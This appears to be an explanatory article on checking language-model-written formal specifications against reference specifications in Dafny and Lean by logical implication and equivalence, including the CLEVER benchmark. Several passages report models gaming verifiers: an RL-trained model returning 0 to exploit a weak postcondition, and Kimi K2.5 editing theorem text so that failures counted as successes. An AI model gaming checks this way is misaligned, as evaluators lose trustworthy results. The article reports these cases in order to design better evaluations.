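# Comparing generated specifications with reference specifications by logical implication and equivalence

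## Specifications, proof checkers and the need for a reference

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves correctly on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. It needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. A person or a tool then finds a proof that the program meets the specification, and software checks the proof. Until recently human experts did nearly all the writing, but large language models now write programs, specifications and proofs. A model that chooses its own specification can choose one that requires very little of the program, and then even a flawless proof establishes very little. One remedy is to compare the model's specification with a reference specification that somebody wrote beforehand and kept from the model, and to require a proof that the two are equivalent or that the model's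 is at least as strict.

### The maximum of an array

Take a program that returns the largest number in an array, a numbered list of values. Its specification has two parts. The *precondition* states what must hold of the input before any guarantee applies. The *postcondition* states the relation between input and output that the program must establish whenever the precondition holds. In Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, the keywords for the two are `requires` and `ensures`, and a first attempt might look like this:

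```
method Largest(s: array<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires s.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < s.Length ==> r >= s[i]
```

The precondition requires the array to be non-empty, since an empty array has no largest element. According to Dafny's introductory guide, the caller must establish a method's precondition, and the method's author may assume it. The postcondition requires the result `r` to be at least as large as the element at every position `i` in the array.

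This looks reasonable, and it is too weak. Consider a program that finds the true maximum and then adds 95. Given the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 100. That is at least as large as every element, and the same holds for its answer on any other non-empty array, so the program meets the specification and a verifier is right to accept it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use this array and this wrong answer to illustrate the gap. What the specification lacks is a clause saying that the result is one of the elements:

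```
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < s.Length && r == s[i]
```

With both clauses in place, exactly one output is permissible for each non-empty array.

The weak specification causes problems even when the program is correct. When a verifier checks code that calls `Largest`, it uses the specification of `Largest` and does not look at its body. Huang and colleagues note that if the calling code needs the result to be an element of the array, this cannot be proved from the first clause alone.

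A precondition can also make a specification too weak. If the precondition is `s.Length == 1`, a program that always returns the first element satisfies both postconditions. At the extreme, every program satisfies a specification whose precondition is always false or whose postcondition is always true. A specification can also be too strong. Without the precondition, both `ensures` clauses must hold for the empty array too, which has no element that the result could equal. No program can meet that specification, so it is called *unsatisfiable*.

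### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker can settle whether code meets its specification, but not whether the specification expresses what somebody wanted. According to Dafny's guide, the tool proves that code matches its annotations "(assuming they are correct, of course!)". Lean's reference manual likewise separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks, the last of them meant for proofs whose authors may be malicious, and even that check cannot exclude a mistake in the statement. What people want from a program is described in ordinary language or not written down at all, so the checker does not receive it as input.

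A model trained to satisfy a verifier can learn to exploit this gap. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on Dafny tasks and rewarded it according to the verifier's verdict. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read some of the programs and found a task where the postcondition required only a non-negative result, and the model had learned to return 0. The specifications came with the tasks, so the model could only exploit existing weaknesses. A model that also writes the specification can introduce new ones, even if nothing in its training encourages it to.

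*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often generated specifications fall short. Five language models wrote specifications and proofs for Rust programs, and Verus, a verifier similar to Dafny, checked the results. Verus could prove the model's specification equivalent to a human-chosen one in only 46.8% of the files it accepted. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a failed proof attempt does not show that the specifications differ. One example, in which the task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists, repeats the array mistake almost exactly. The generated postcondition fixes the length of the result but does not require the result to belong to the collection, so for a collection holding [1, 2] and [3] it permits the answer [9].

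Acceptance is also a poor basis for choosing between systems. Wang and colleagues compared two systems for generating specifications, AutoVerus and StarVerus, both running GPT-4o. AutoVerus had the higher acceptance rate, 77.0% compared with 73.4%, but 12.6% of its specifications had a postcondition that is always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

Screening for such empty postconditions would probably catch few bad specifications. In a failure analysis of 115 cases, *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training models to write Dafny, counted 4 trivial specifications and 60 that were merely too weak. The programs in the larger group often passed the verifier. The typical bad specification seems to be like the first version of `Largest`, which has real content but is missing a clause, and recognising it requires something to compare it with.

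### Lean and Dafny

Most work on such comparisons uses one of two systems, which differ in who supplies the proof and in what a failure means.

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or a model states a theorem, for instance that `Largest` meets its postcondition on every non-empty array, and then builds the proof, mostly with *tactics*, which are commands that reduce a goal to simpler goals until none remains. The tactics must produce a complete proof object, which a small program called the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the result, as Lean's documentation points out. Lean does allow the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, so a careful user also checks the list of axioms behind a theorem, where any leftover `sorry` appears. If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true and another proof may work. Showing that the theorem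 is false takes a counterexample or a proof of its negation.

Dafny requires less of the writer, who supplies the program, the specification and some hints but does not write out the proof. The hints are chiefly loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Dafny turns all of this into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"). An SMT solver is a program that tries to decide whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. In effect, Z3 looks for a case in which the program breaks its specification, and the program passes if Z3 establishes that no such case exists.

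The words "tries to" in that definition matter because a solver cannot always reach an answer. For some kinds of formula, it can in principle always do so, but for others, according to the tutorial of cvc5, another SMT solver, it relies on heuristics that often work well. No algorithm can settle every formula that a verifier might produce, so Z3 can also answer "unknown" instead of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", according to a University of Waterloo tutorial. A failed check in Dafny can therefore mean either that the code and the specification conflict or that the solver did not manage to prove something true. It can be difficult to tell which, according to Dafny's guide. Dafny's advice on failed proofs includes a warning that if a solver has too many irrelevant facts, a slight change to the goal may turn a success into a timeout or a failure.

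In both systems, then, a check can end without a proof or a counterexample. Such a result is *inconclusive*, and we can infer nothing about the specification from it.

Until recently, the main obstacle to this was a shortage of proofs. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, that the best general-purpose model they tried, OpenAI's o3, proved code correct in 4.9% of tasks with one attempt at each. That figure is now well out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had produced proofs, checked by Lean's kernel, of all 1,325 theorems arising from a benchmark of 1,007 Rust problems, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

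In that experiment, the agents could fill in the proof but had to keep the theorem's text identical byte for byte. This is a sensible safeguard when people have supplied the specification. It can't be applied when the model writes the specification, because the model is then writing the theorem, and there is no existing text to keep fixed.

### Comparing with a reference

A *reference specification* fills that place. Someone writes it in advance for the same task, and the model is not shown it. Many papers call it the "ground truth". The model receives a description in ordinary language, or sometimes code, and writes its own version, the *generated specification*. The checker must then establish whether either specification implies the other. VERINA and CLEVER, both Lean benchmarks, work broadly this way. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER.

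When a task already has a good reference specification, we have the model write its own only to measure or train its ability to write specifications, in the hope that it will then do well on tasks for which nobody has written one.

The comparison has two directions. A generated specification is *at least as strong* as the reference if it accepts every input that the reference accepts and, on those inputs, allows no output that the reference forbids. Ye and colleagues call such a specification *sound*, and they call it *complete* if it is no stronger than the reference. If both hold, each specification implies the other and the two are *equivalent*. CLEVER's name for a proof of this is an "isomorphism"; "equivalence proof" is plainer. (Huang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" for something else, the relation between a specification and a program.)

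Suppose the reference for `Largest` has both `ensures` clauses and the generated specification has only the first. The generated specification allows every output that the reference allows, so it is complete. It is not sound, because it allows 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and the reference does not. If a generated specification is sound, meaning it is at least as strong as the reference, then any code that meets it also meets the reference.

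If the reference and the generated specification are both unsatisfiable, a proof of equivalence may succeed just because no program satisfies either. Such an equivalence is *vacuous* and gives no evidence of whether the model interpreted the task correctly.

Comparing the two texts would be much easier, but wording is a poor guide to meaning. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write a specification for the array maximum from a one-line description. The paper's own version required a length of at least 1 and joined the two postconditions into a single clause, while GPT-4's required a length greater than 0 and kept them separate. Dafny proved the two equivalent automatically. Specifications can also differ in meaning when any measure of textual similarity would rate them a near-perfect match. For example, replacing `>=` with `>` in the first clause of `Largest` makes the full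 specification unsatisfiable, since no element of an array is larger than every element including itself.

A more serious alternative is to test the specification instead of the program, by checking whether it allows a concrete pair of input and output. A good specification allows the correct pairs and rejects the wrong ones. For the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], Huang and colleagues try the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3. The weak postcondition rejects only 3, so it fails these tests. It would have passed if all the wrong outputs had been too small.

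Unlike a set of tests, a proof of implication covers every input and output. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Verus proved 63.2% of the accepted specifications that passed all their available tests equivalent to the reference. Some of the remainder may be equivalent too, so this figure alone does not show that the tests were inadequate. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers altered 395 specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to their references, producing 943 versions, and confirmed that each was stronger or weaker than the original. The tests caught 771 of these but missed all 72 with stronger postconditions. This is roughly what one would expect, because the programs still met the stronger postconditions, and the correct outputs in the tests came from running reference programs that presumably behave the same way.

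One remaining advantage of tests is that a failed test usually comes with a specific input and output that a person can inspect, while a failed proof leaves open whether a failing input exists.

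## What "equivalent" and "at least as strong" mean for specifications

### The programs that meet a specification

A specification separates the programs that meet it from those that do not, so one way to compare two specifications is to compare the two sets of programs. Write P(x) for "the input x satisfies the precondition" and Q(x, y) for "the postcondition allows the output y on the input x". Treat a program as a function f that returns one output, f(x), for every input x. Then f meets the specification (P, Q) if

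P(x) → Q(x, f(x)) for every x.

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If an input violates the precondition, the left side is false, so the whole condition holds no matter what f returns.

Below, (P, Q) is the reference specification and (P̂, Q̂) is the generated one. Ye and colleagues use the same notation and start from the same sets. In terms of those sets, the generated specification is sound if every program that meets it also meets the reference, complete if every program that meets the reference also meets it, and equivalent to the reference if the same programs meet both.

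The definition assumes that f always returns something. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) does not. In its notation, a statement about a program's result applies only if the program finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, even "false". Lean and Dafny normally rule this out by also requiring a proof of termination.

### Proving that one specification is at least as strong

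Nobody can go through all possible programs, so a usable test has to look at the formulas alone. Two conditions are enough to show that the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference (the symbol ∧ means "and"):

- P(x) → P̂(x), for every input x;
- P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) → Q(x, y), for every input x and output y.

The proof is short. Let f be any program that meets the generated specification, and let x be any input for which P(x) holds.

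1. P implies P̂, so P̂(x) holds.
2. Since f meets (P̂, Q̂), it follows that Q̂(x, f(x)) holds.
3. Both P(x) and Q̂(x, f(x)) are now true, so the condition on postconditions, with f(x) in place of y, gives Q(x, f(x)).

Since x could be any input satisfying P, f meets the reference.

Hoare's "rules of consequence" already contain most of this argument. If a program establishes some result, it also establishes everything that result implies. If it does so whenever a certain precondition holds, it also does so under any other precondition that implies that one. Together, these rules show that a program that meets (P̂, Q̂) also meets (P, Q) if P implies P̂ and Q̂ implies Q. The derivation above requires slightly less, because Q̂ only has to imply Q when P(x) holds. We can assume P(x) when comparing the postconditions because x always stands for the original input, so P(x) stays true. Hoare's assertions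 describe program variables, which can change while the program runs, so a precondition that was true at the start may be false by the end.

A specification is stronger if it has a more permissive precondition and a more restrictive postcondition. The precondition limits what the caller may do, so loosening it means the program has to handle more inputs. The postcondition limits what the program may do, so tightening it leaves fewer acceptable outputs. Both changes make the programmer's job harder.

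An example from Ye and colleagues shows the effect for preconditions. The task is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from 0, and the reference precondition is k < size. If a model writes k < size − 1, the formula is stricter but the specification is weaker. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], this precondition is unsound because it excludes k = 4, the last element, so a program could return anything in that case and still pass. If the model instead writes k < size + 1, the program must also handle k = 5, where there is nothing to remove. This precondition is sound, since it covers every case in the reference, but it isn't complete.

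The postcondition test is limited to inputs satisfying P because the reference requires nothing on other inputs, so the generated specification cannot conflict with it there. Without P, the test would also compare the generated postcondition with the reference postcondition on inputs where the latter was not meant to apply and may not make sense. For example, a postcondition about the maximum of an array has no meaning when the array is empty.

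The two conditions are also very nearly necessary. Suppose that some program f meets the generated specification, and that every program that meets it also meets the reference. Let x be any input satisfying P and y any output satisfying Q̂(x, y), and let g be the program that returns y on x and otherwise behaves like f. Then g still meets the generated specification, so by assumption it meets the reference. Hence Q(x, y) holds, which proves the condition on postconditions.

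The same argument almost proves the condition on preconditions. If P̂ excludes an input that P accepts, f can return anything on that input and still meet the generated specification, so the reference must allow every output there. A sensible reference will have few such inputs, if any. The argument assumes that at least one program meets the generated specification. If none does, the conclusion can be false.

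### Four specifications for the array maximum

Let the reference be the full specification of `Largest`, with its precondition and both `ensures` clauses. Consider four specifications that a model might produce in its place:

- One drops the membership clause, which requires the result to be one of the elements.
- One excludes arrays of length one. Its precondition is that the length is greater than 1, and its postcondition is the same as the reference's.
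- One also handles empty arrays. It has no precondition. For a non-empty array it has the reference's postcondition, and for an empty array it requires the result 0.
- One keeps the precondition and has the postcondition "false".

The table shows which of the four implications hold for each of them. For each implication that fails, it gives an array (and, where needed, an output) as a counterexample.

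| Generated specification | P → P̂ | P ∧ Q̂ → Q | P̂ → P | P ∧ Q → Q̂ | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the membership clause | holds | fails: [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with output 100 | holds | holds | weaker |
| Excludes arrays of length one | fails: [7] | holds | holds | holds | weaker |
| Also handles empty arrays | holds | holds | fails: [ ] | holds | stronger |
| Has the postcondition "false" | holds | holds | holds | fails: [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with output 5 | stronger, but no program can meet it |

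The columns P → P̂ and P ∧ Q̂ → Q together make up soundness, and the next two columns make up completeness. Each candidate fails exactly one of the four conditions, so an equivalence test rejects them all. A test that checks only whether the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference rejects only the two weak candidates.

Accepting the specification that handles empty arrays seems right, because any program that meets it returns the true maximum of every non-empty array, which is all the reference requires. Without P on the left, the test would reject this specification as too weak, even though it is more demanding than the reference. On the empty array with output 0, the generated postcondition holds but the reference's does not, since an empty array has no element equal to 0.

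Models do write specifications like this. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) manually compares generated Dafny specifications with experts' versions for 110 programs. In three, the generated precondition was weaker than the description called for but consistent with it. For example, `MaxDistEqual` was supposed to require a non-empty array. The model omitted that requirement, but the program still handled empty arrays safely.

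The choice between the two tests seems to matter more for some models than for others. Sosso and colleagues looked at cases in CLEVER where the generated specification and the reference differed but both were defensible readings of the task. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 22 of these. Fifteen were stronger than the reference, one was weaker, and six were incomparable, meaning that neither specification implied the other. CLEVER requires equivalence, so it rejected all 22, whereas a one-way test would have accepted the fifteen stronger ones. Kimi K2.5's specifications were also more often stronger than weaker (22 against 7), but GPT-5.4's were more often weaker (12 against 4), so a one-way test would have helped it much less. Sosso and colleagues attribute Claude's pattern partly to the references, which tend to be too permissive (for example, they often leave behaviour on invalid inputs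 unspecified).

The postcondition "false" shows what a one-way test costs. No program meets it, so it is trivially true that every program meeting it also meets the reference. By this standard "false" is at least as strong as any specification whose precondition it shares. A one-way test therefore needs a companion, such as a requirement that the model also supply a program and a proof that the program meets the generated specification. The equivalence test needs no such help here, because the output 5 on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] already refutes the implication from Q to Q̂. (It would need help if the reference were unsatisfiable too, since the equivalence could then be vacuous.)

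### The same programs, written differently

If all four implications hold, the two preconditions agree everywhere and the two postconditions agree wherever the preconditions hold, so exactly the same programs meet both specifications. The same programs can also meet both specifications when one of the implications fails, because a writer can move a condition from the precondition into the postcondition. For example, a specification for `Largest` could have no precondition and the postcondition "if the array is non-empty, the result is its largest element". A program that meets it may return anything on an empty array, as the reference also allows, so the same programs meet both. But P̂ → P fails on the empty array, and the four-way test would mark the precondition as incomplete.

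This verdict is not obviously a mistake. The same programs satisfy both specifications, but the rules for callers differ. Under the reference, Dafny rejects any call where it cannot show that the array is non-empty. Under the rewritten version, it accepts the call, but with no guarantee about the result. The difference is notational if we only want to know which programs are correct, but it may well matter to someone who wants to use the specification inside a larger verified program.

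Some systems use an even stricter comparison. *SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which generates verified Dafny programs, compares preconditions by P ↔ P̂ and postconditions by Q ↔ Q̂, where ↔ means that each side implies the other, and checks both as Dafny lemmas. As the paper states it, the postcondition check is not limited to inputs satisfying P, so it can fail because of inputs that both preconditions exclude. For example, suppose both specifications require a non-empty array, and the generated postcondition begins with a redundant "if the array is non-empty". On an empty array with output 0, this postcondition is true and the reference's is false, so the check fails, although the same programs satisfy both specifications and callers get the same guarantees from each.

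The completeness test has a smaller problem. Repeating the earlier proof with the two specifications swapped gives the postcondition requirement P̂ ∧ Q → Q̂, with the generated precondition on the left, but Ye and colleagues use P in both directions. This doesn't affect a verdict of equivalence, since P and P̂ must then agree, but it can affect the separate completeness score. Suppose a model excludes arrays of length one in the precondition and repeats "the length is greater than 1" in the postcondition. Every program that meets the reference also meets this specification, but P ∧ Q → Q̂ fails on [7] with output 7.

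In practice, a prover usually proves an equivalence as separate implications. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), an evaluation of generated specifications in Lean, describes a method that tries to prove that a generated postcondition implies its reference and that the reference implies the generated postcondition. The method counts the two as equivalent only if both proofs succeed, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

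### Pointwise and whole-program equivalence

So far, a postcondition has related one input to one output. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of a specification. In one of its examples, a program must sort the elements at positions divisible by three and leave the others where they are. The specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in order and the other positions unchanged, and it doesn't refer to the program that produced the output.

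Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, chose a more general form, in which the specification receives the whole program as well as an input. Write S(f, x) for a specification of this kind. It can refer to f(x), but also to what f returns on other inputs, and this opens up two ways to state that S and Ŝ are equivalent:

- *Pointwise*: for every program f and every input x, S(f, x) ↔ Ŝ(f, x).
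- *Over whole programs*: for every program f, (S(f, x) for every x) ↔ (Ŝ(f, x) for every x).

Only the position of "for every x" differs. Pointwise equivalence implies whole-program equivalence, because two statements that agree on each input also agree on all inputs together. The reverse can fail, and the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, … provide an example. Thakur and colleagues print two specifications for a program that computes them, originally to illustrate a different point, namely that a specification can give away the implementation. The *recurrence* specification constrains the program's own answers:

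f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, and f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) for n ≥ 2.

The *direct* specification defines the nth Fibonacci number F(n) separately, without mentioning f, and then requires f(n) = F(n).

The same programs satisfy both specifications. Suppose f satisfies the recurrence on every input. Then it is correct for 0 and 1. If it is correct for all numbers below n, then f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2) = F(n), so it is also correct for n. By induction, it is correct for every input. Conversely, a program that always returns F(n) satisfies the recurrence because the Fibonacci numbers do.

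At a single input, however, the two can disagree. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the recurrence at n = 2, since f(2) = f(1) + f(0) becomes 0 = 0 + 0, but it violates the direct specification, which requires f(2) = 1. The program violates the recurrence only at n = 1. Conversely, a program that returns 5 on input 5 and 0 on everything else satisfies the direct specification at n = 5 but violates the recurrence there, since 5 is not 0 + 0. So neither specification implies the other pointwise, and a benchmark that required pointwise equivalence would reject a good specification.

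CLEVER's theorem has the whole-program form, with "for all inputs" inside each side of the equivalence. This seems better for specifications that can mention the program. Any pointwise proof also proves the whole-program statement, and the whole-program form allows an induction like the one above when a pointwise proof is impossible. Many proofs will not need such an induction. In an example that Thakur and colleagues give in full, the task is to add two integers x and y. The reference requires that the result minus x minus y is 0, and the generated specification requires that the result is x + y. The proof of either requirement for a particular x and y uses the other only for the same x and y.

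If each specification refers to f only through f(x), and some program meets both, the two forms of equivalence coincide, by the earlier argument about altering a program's answer on a single input. If no program meets either specification, specifications that differ pointwise can be equivalent over whole programs. For example, no program meets the postcondition "false", and none meets the full postcondition for `Largest` without its precondition, because no output satisfies it on an empty array. The two are therefore vacuously equivalent over whole programs. They are not pointwise equivalent, since for the input [7] the `Largest` postcondition allows the output 7 and "false" allows no output.

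### Specification matching before language models

Computer scientists worked out most of these relations in the 1990s to determine whether one piece of software could safely replace another. Hoare had already pointed out that a subroutine can always be replaced by another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. The later researchers studied how far the criterion itself could change.

Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, studied the question for object-oriented programs, where code written for objects of one type often receives objects of a more specialised type, a subtype. They required that anything provable about objects of the general type also hold for objects of the subtype. For each operation, the general type's precondition must therefore imply the subtype's, and the subtype's postcondition must imply the general type's. In their running example,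 `get` removes an arbitrary element from a bag, and `pop` removes the most recently added element from a stack. A stack can stand in for a bag because `get` is allowed to remove the most recently added element, but a bag can't stand in for a stack because `get` may remove a different one.

*Specification Matching of Software Components* (Zaremski and Wing, 1997) defines eight kinds of match for functions, intended for searching program libraries. A programmer would write a specification as a query, and a tool would look for library functions whose specifications matched it. The query corresponds to the reference specification here, and the library function's specification to the generated one. The table below translates six of the eight kinds into the notation used above and applies them to the four candidates and to the version that moves the precondition into the postcondition.

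| Match | Condition | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pre/post | (P ↔ P̂) ∧ (Q̂ ↔ Q) | none |
| Exact predicate | (P̂ → Q̂) ↔ (P → Q) | moved precondition |
| Plug-in | (P → P̂) ∧ (Q̂ → Q) | "false" |
| Guarded plug-in | (P → P̂) ∧ (P̂ ∧ Q̂ → Q) | "false" |
| Generalized | (P̂ → Q̂) → (P → Q) | also handles empty arrays; "false"; moved precondition |
| Specialized | (P → Q) → (P̂ → Q̂) | drops membership; excludes length one; moved precondition |

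The remaining two matches compare only postconditions, with or without P̂ as an assumption. They suit a programmer who is willing to check the library function's precondition separately before each call. The specification that excludes arrays of length one passes both.

Several current methods appear in this table under older names. The comparison Liu and colleagues state is the exact pre/post match, and Liskov and Wing's pair of rules is the plug-in match. Exact predicate match is pointwise equivalence for specifications that relate an input to an output. Generalized match is the corresponding one-way test. If at least one program meets the generated specification, generalized match holds exactly when every program that meets the generated specification also meets the reference.

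The guarded plug-in match is close to the pair of conditions derived earlier, but it assumes P̂ where the derivation assumes P. Zaremski and Wing were thinking of library functions whose postconditions make no sense outside their own preconditions. For example, they could not prove that `pop` returns a stack one element smaller without assuming that the stack is non-empty. Assuming P̂ solves that problem, but it doesn't help when a function accepts more inputs than the query asked for, because P̂ also holds on the extra inputs. The specification that also handles empty arrays therefore fails the guarded plug-in match.

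Fischer and Snelting, in *Reuse by Contract*, noticed the same problem in their work on library search. They wanted a function to match even if its results on the additional inputs did not fit the query, so they compared postconditions only where the query's precondition holds. Their formula is the pair of conditions used above. Zaremski and Wing describe an equivalent rule from work on subtyping, proposed by Dhara and Leavens in 1996, that combines generalized match with P → P̂.

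The early tools also had difficulty proving matches in practice. Zaremski and Wing used a proof assistant called the Larch Prover. Their main examples included 11 matches that did not follow from a stronger match. The prover proved four of these without help, three needed guidance on proof strategy, and four needed both guidance and additional lemmas. They suggested also trying to prove the negation of any match the prover failed to prove, which VERINA's evaluator now does.

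Fischer and Snelting expected a large library to produce thousands of simple proof tasks, nearly all of them false, so they applied faster filters first, including a search for counterexamples in small models. They also worried about near misses, where a library function differs only slightly from the query but fails the proof outright because theorem provers cannot identify a statement as "almost provable". Similarly, a generated specification that lacks one clause fails the equivalence test just as a specification for an entirely different task would. Scoring the four implications separately does show whether the error is in the precondition or the postcondition, and whether it makes the specification too weak or too strong.

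## CLEVER: a proof of equivalence in Lean

CLEVER, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues announced in May 2025, contains 161 programming problems in Lean. To solve a problem, a model must write two proofs that Lean accepts. The first shows that the model's specification is equivalent to the reference specification, and the second shows that its program meets the reference specification.

The problems come from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises that researchers at OpenAI published in 2021. Three of the exercises have no Lean version. Two of these depend on Python values whose type can vary. The third requires an MD5 checksum. Any specification of it has to spell out the computation, and Thakur and colleagues found no popular Lean hashing library to refer to.

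CLEVER was motivated partly by FVAPPS, an earlier Lean benchmark with specifications written by a language model. In one FVAPPS problem, the program has to find the smallest number of coins that wins over every voter in an election. The specification requires only that the answer is not negative, is at most the total of the prices, and is 0 in two special cases. Thakur and colleagues point out that a program that always returns 0 meets this specification. They therefore wrote CLEVER's references by hand. Each problem took an average of about 25 minutes to write and 15 minutes for a colleague to review, or roughly 107 hours in total. Some of the harder references took more than an hour.

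### The four steps

The table shows what the model receives at each step, going by the example prompts in the paper, and what Lean then checks.

| Step | The model receives | The model writes | Lean checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the description | a specification | that it compiles |
| 2 | the description, the reference and its own specification | a proof that the two specifications are equivalent | the proof |
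| 3 | the description, the reference and some tests | a program | that it compiles and passes the tests |
| 4 | the description, the reference and the program | a proof that the program meets the reference | the proof |

So the reference is secret only in step 1. The model has to see it in step 2, since it cannot prove a theorem about a specification without knowing what the specification is. (For step 3, the paper's pseudocode lists the model's own specification instead of the reference.)

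Each problem is a Lean file with gaps marked by the placeholder `sorry`. According to Sosso and colleagues, the testing software puts the model's answers into a new Lean script and checks that the script compiles and that no `sorry` remains. The file already contains the statements of both theorems. The equivalence theorem refers to the model's specification by a fixed name, `generated_spec`, so its wording can stay the same whatever specification the model writes.

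In early runs by Sosso and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave unchanged, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, so the researchers added a check that restores the original text.

### The equivalence theorem

For a program that takes two integers, the theorem is:

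```
theorem spec_isomorphism :
  ∀ impl,
    (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔
    (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y)
```

Here `problem_spec` is the reference, and `impl` (for "implementation") stands for any program of the right type. The statement means that, for every such program, it satisfies the reference on all inputs if and only if it satisfies the generated specification on all inputs. This is the whole-program form of equivalence.

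Neither specification has a separate precondition. If a task needs one, it goes inside the specification as the left side of an implication, so that the output must meet the requirements only if the input is acceptable. The proof therefore has two directions instead of four, and the result doesn't depend on whether a writer treats a condition as part of the precondition or the postcondition. The version of `Largest` that moves its precondition into the postcondition would count as equivalent here, although the four-way test marks it as incomplete.

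The format is less convenient for other tools. *WybeCoder* (2026) translates CLEVER for a system that relies on an SMT solver. SMT solvers handle many small conditions well but large compound statements poorly, so *WybeCoder* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each reference into `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and people then reviewed the result.

### Adding two integers

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. Thakur and colleagues print the reference and a specification that a model wrote. Both apply to a program `impl` and two integers x and y. The reference states that there is some number r such that the program returns r on x and y, and r − x − y = 0. The generated specification is simply `impl x y = x + y`.

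Other references also begin by stating that a result exists, and comments in them label this pattern "program termination". Requiring that a result exists adds nothing logically, because in Lean a function of this type has a value for every pair of integers, so the whole reference is equivalent to `impl x y - x - y = 0`.

To prove the equivalence, fix any program `impl`. A tactic called `apply Iff.intro` splits the "if and only if" into two implications.

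*From the reference to the generated specification.* Assume that `impl` satisfies the reference on all inputs, and take any integers x and y. For these two numbers, the assumption gives

impl x y − x − y = 0.

The goal is `impl x y = x + y`, which follows by adding x and y to both sides. The tactic `linarith`, which handles linear equations and inequalities, finds this step automatically.

*From the generated specification to the reference.* Assume that impl x y = x + y on all inputs, and again take any x and y. The goal, after Lean has unfolded the definition of the reference, is impl x y − x − y = 0. Replacing impl x y with x + y turns this into

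(x + y) − x − y = 0,

which is true by algebra, and the tactic `ring` proves identities of this kind.

Both directions are necessary. If the model had written `impl x y ≥ x + y`, the first direction would still hold, because a program that returns the exact sum returns something at least as large as the sum. The second would fail, because a program that always returns x + y + 1 meets this specification but not the reference.

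The model's program is `x + y`, and the proof that it meets the reference reduces to the same identity, (x + y) − x − y = 0. This proof takes about five tactics, while the equivalence proof takes about fifteen.

### Why the program has to meet the reference

The model writes its own specification but has to prove its program correct against the reference specification. If it has already proved the two equivalent, the choice makes little logical difference, because the same programs meet both specifications and a proof against one carries over to the other.

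Thakur and colleagues wanted to judge programs independently of the model's ability to write specifications. A model can therefore get credit for steps 3 and 4 even if it wrote a wrong specification in step 1, or wrote a correct one but could not prove the equivalence.

The rule also limits the harm from vacuous equivalences. A model may prove an unsatisfiable specification equivalent to an unsatisfiable reference, but it cannot solve the problem end to end, because step 4 requires a program that meets the reference, and no such program exists.

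Writing such a program and proof for every problem in advance would have shown that all the reference specifications are satisfiable. Thakur and colleagues did this by hand for only a small random sample, with proofs 10 to 225 lines long.

### References that a model cannot copy into its program

Since the model sees the reference when it writes the program, a careless reference could give away the answer. Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with problem 72, where the program has to decide whether a list q is a palindrome whose elements add up to at most w. The simplest specification is

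result ↔ (q is a palindrome) ∧ (the sum of q is at most w).

GPT-4o used the right-hand side as its program, then proved it correct by doing little more than unfolding definitions. The program and proof are correct, but copying the right-hand side doesn't show that a model can write a program or reason about it, the two abilities the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Their remedy was to make the references "non-computable", by which they mean statements built from quantifiers and logical connectives that Lean cannot simply run as code. For problem 72 they print a version with four conditions:

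- if the result is true, then q is a palindrome;
- if the result is true, then the sum is at most w;
- if q is not a palindrome, then the result is false;
- if the sum is not at most w, then the result is false.

Given this version, GPT-4o wrote a program that compares the list with its reversal, but the model's proof failed to compile. A complete proof has to connect the two ways of describing a palindrome.

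"Non-computable" is a loose term here. Lean can evaluate "q is a palindrome" and "the sum is at most w", since it accepted both as parts of GPT-4o's first program. It could also evaluate the four conditions for any particular list, bound and result, but there is no longer a single expression for the answer.

The printed reference also loses part of the meaning. "If q is not a palindrome, then the result is false" means the same as "if the result is true, then q is a palindrome", and the two conditions about the sum are also equivalent to each other. None of the four conditions requires the program to return true, so a program that always returns false meets the printed reference, although the simple version with ↔ would have excluded it.

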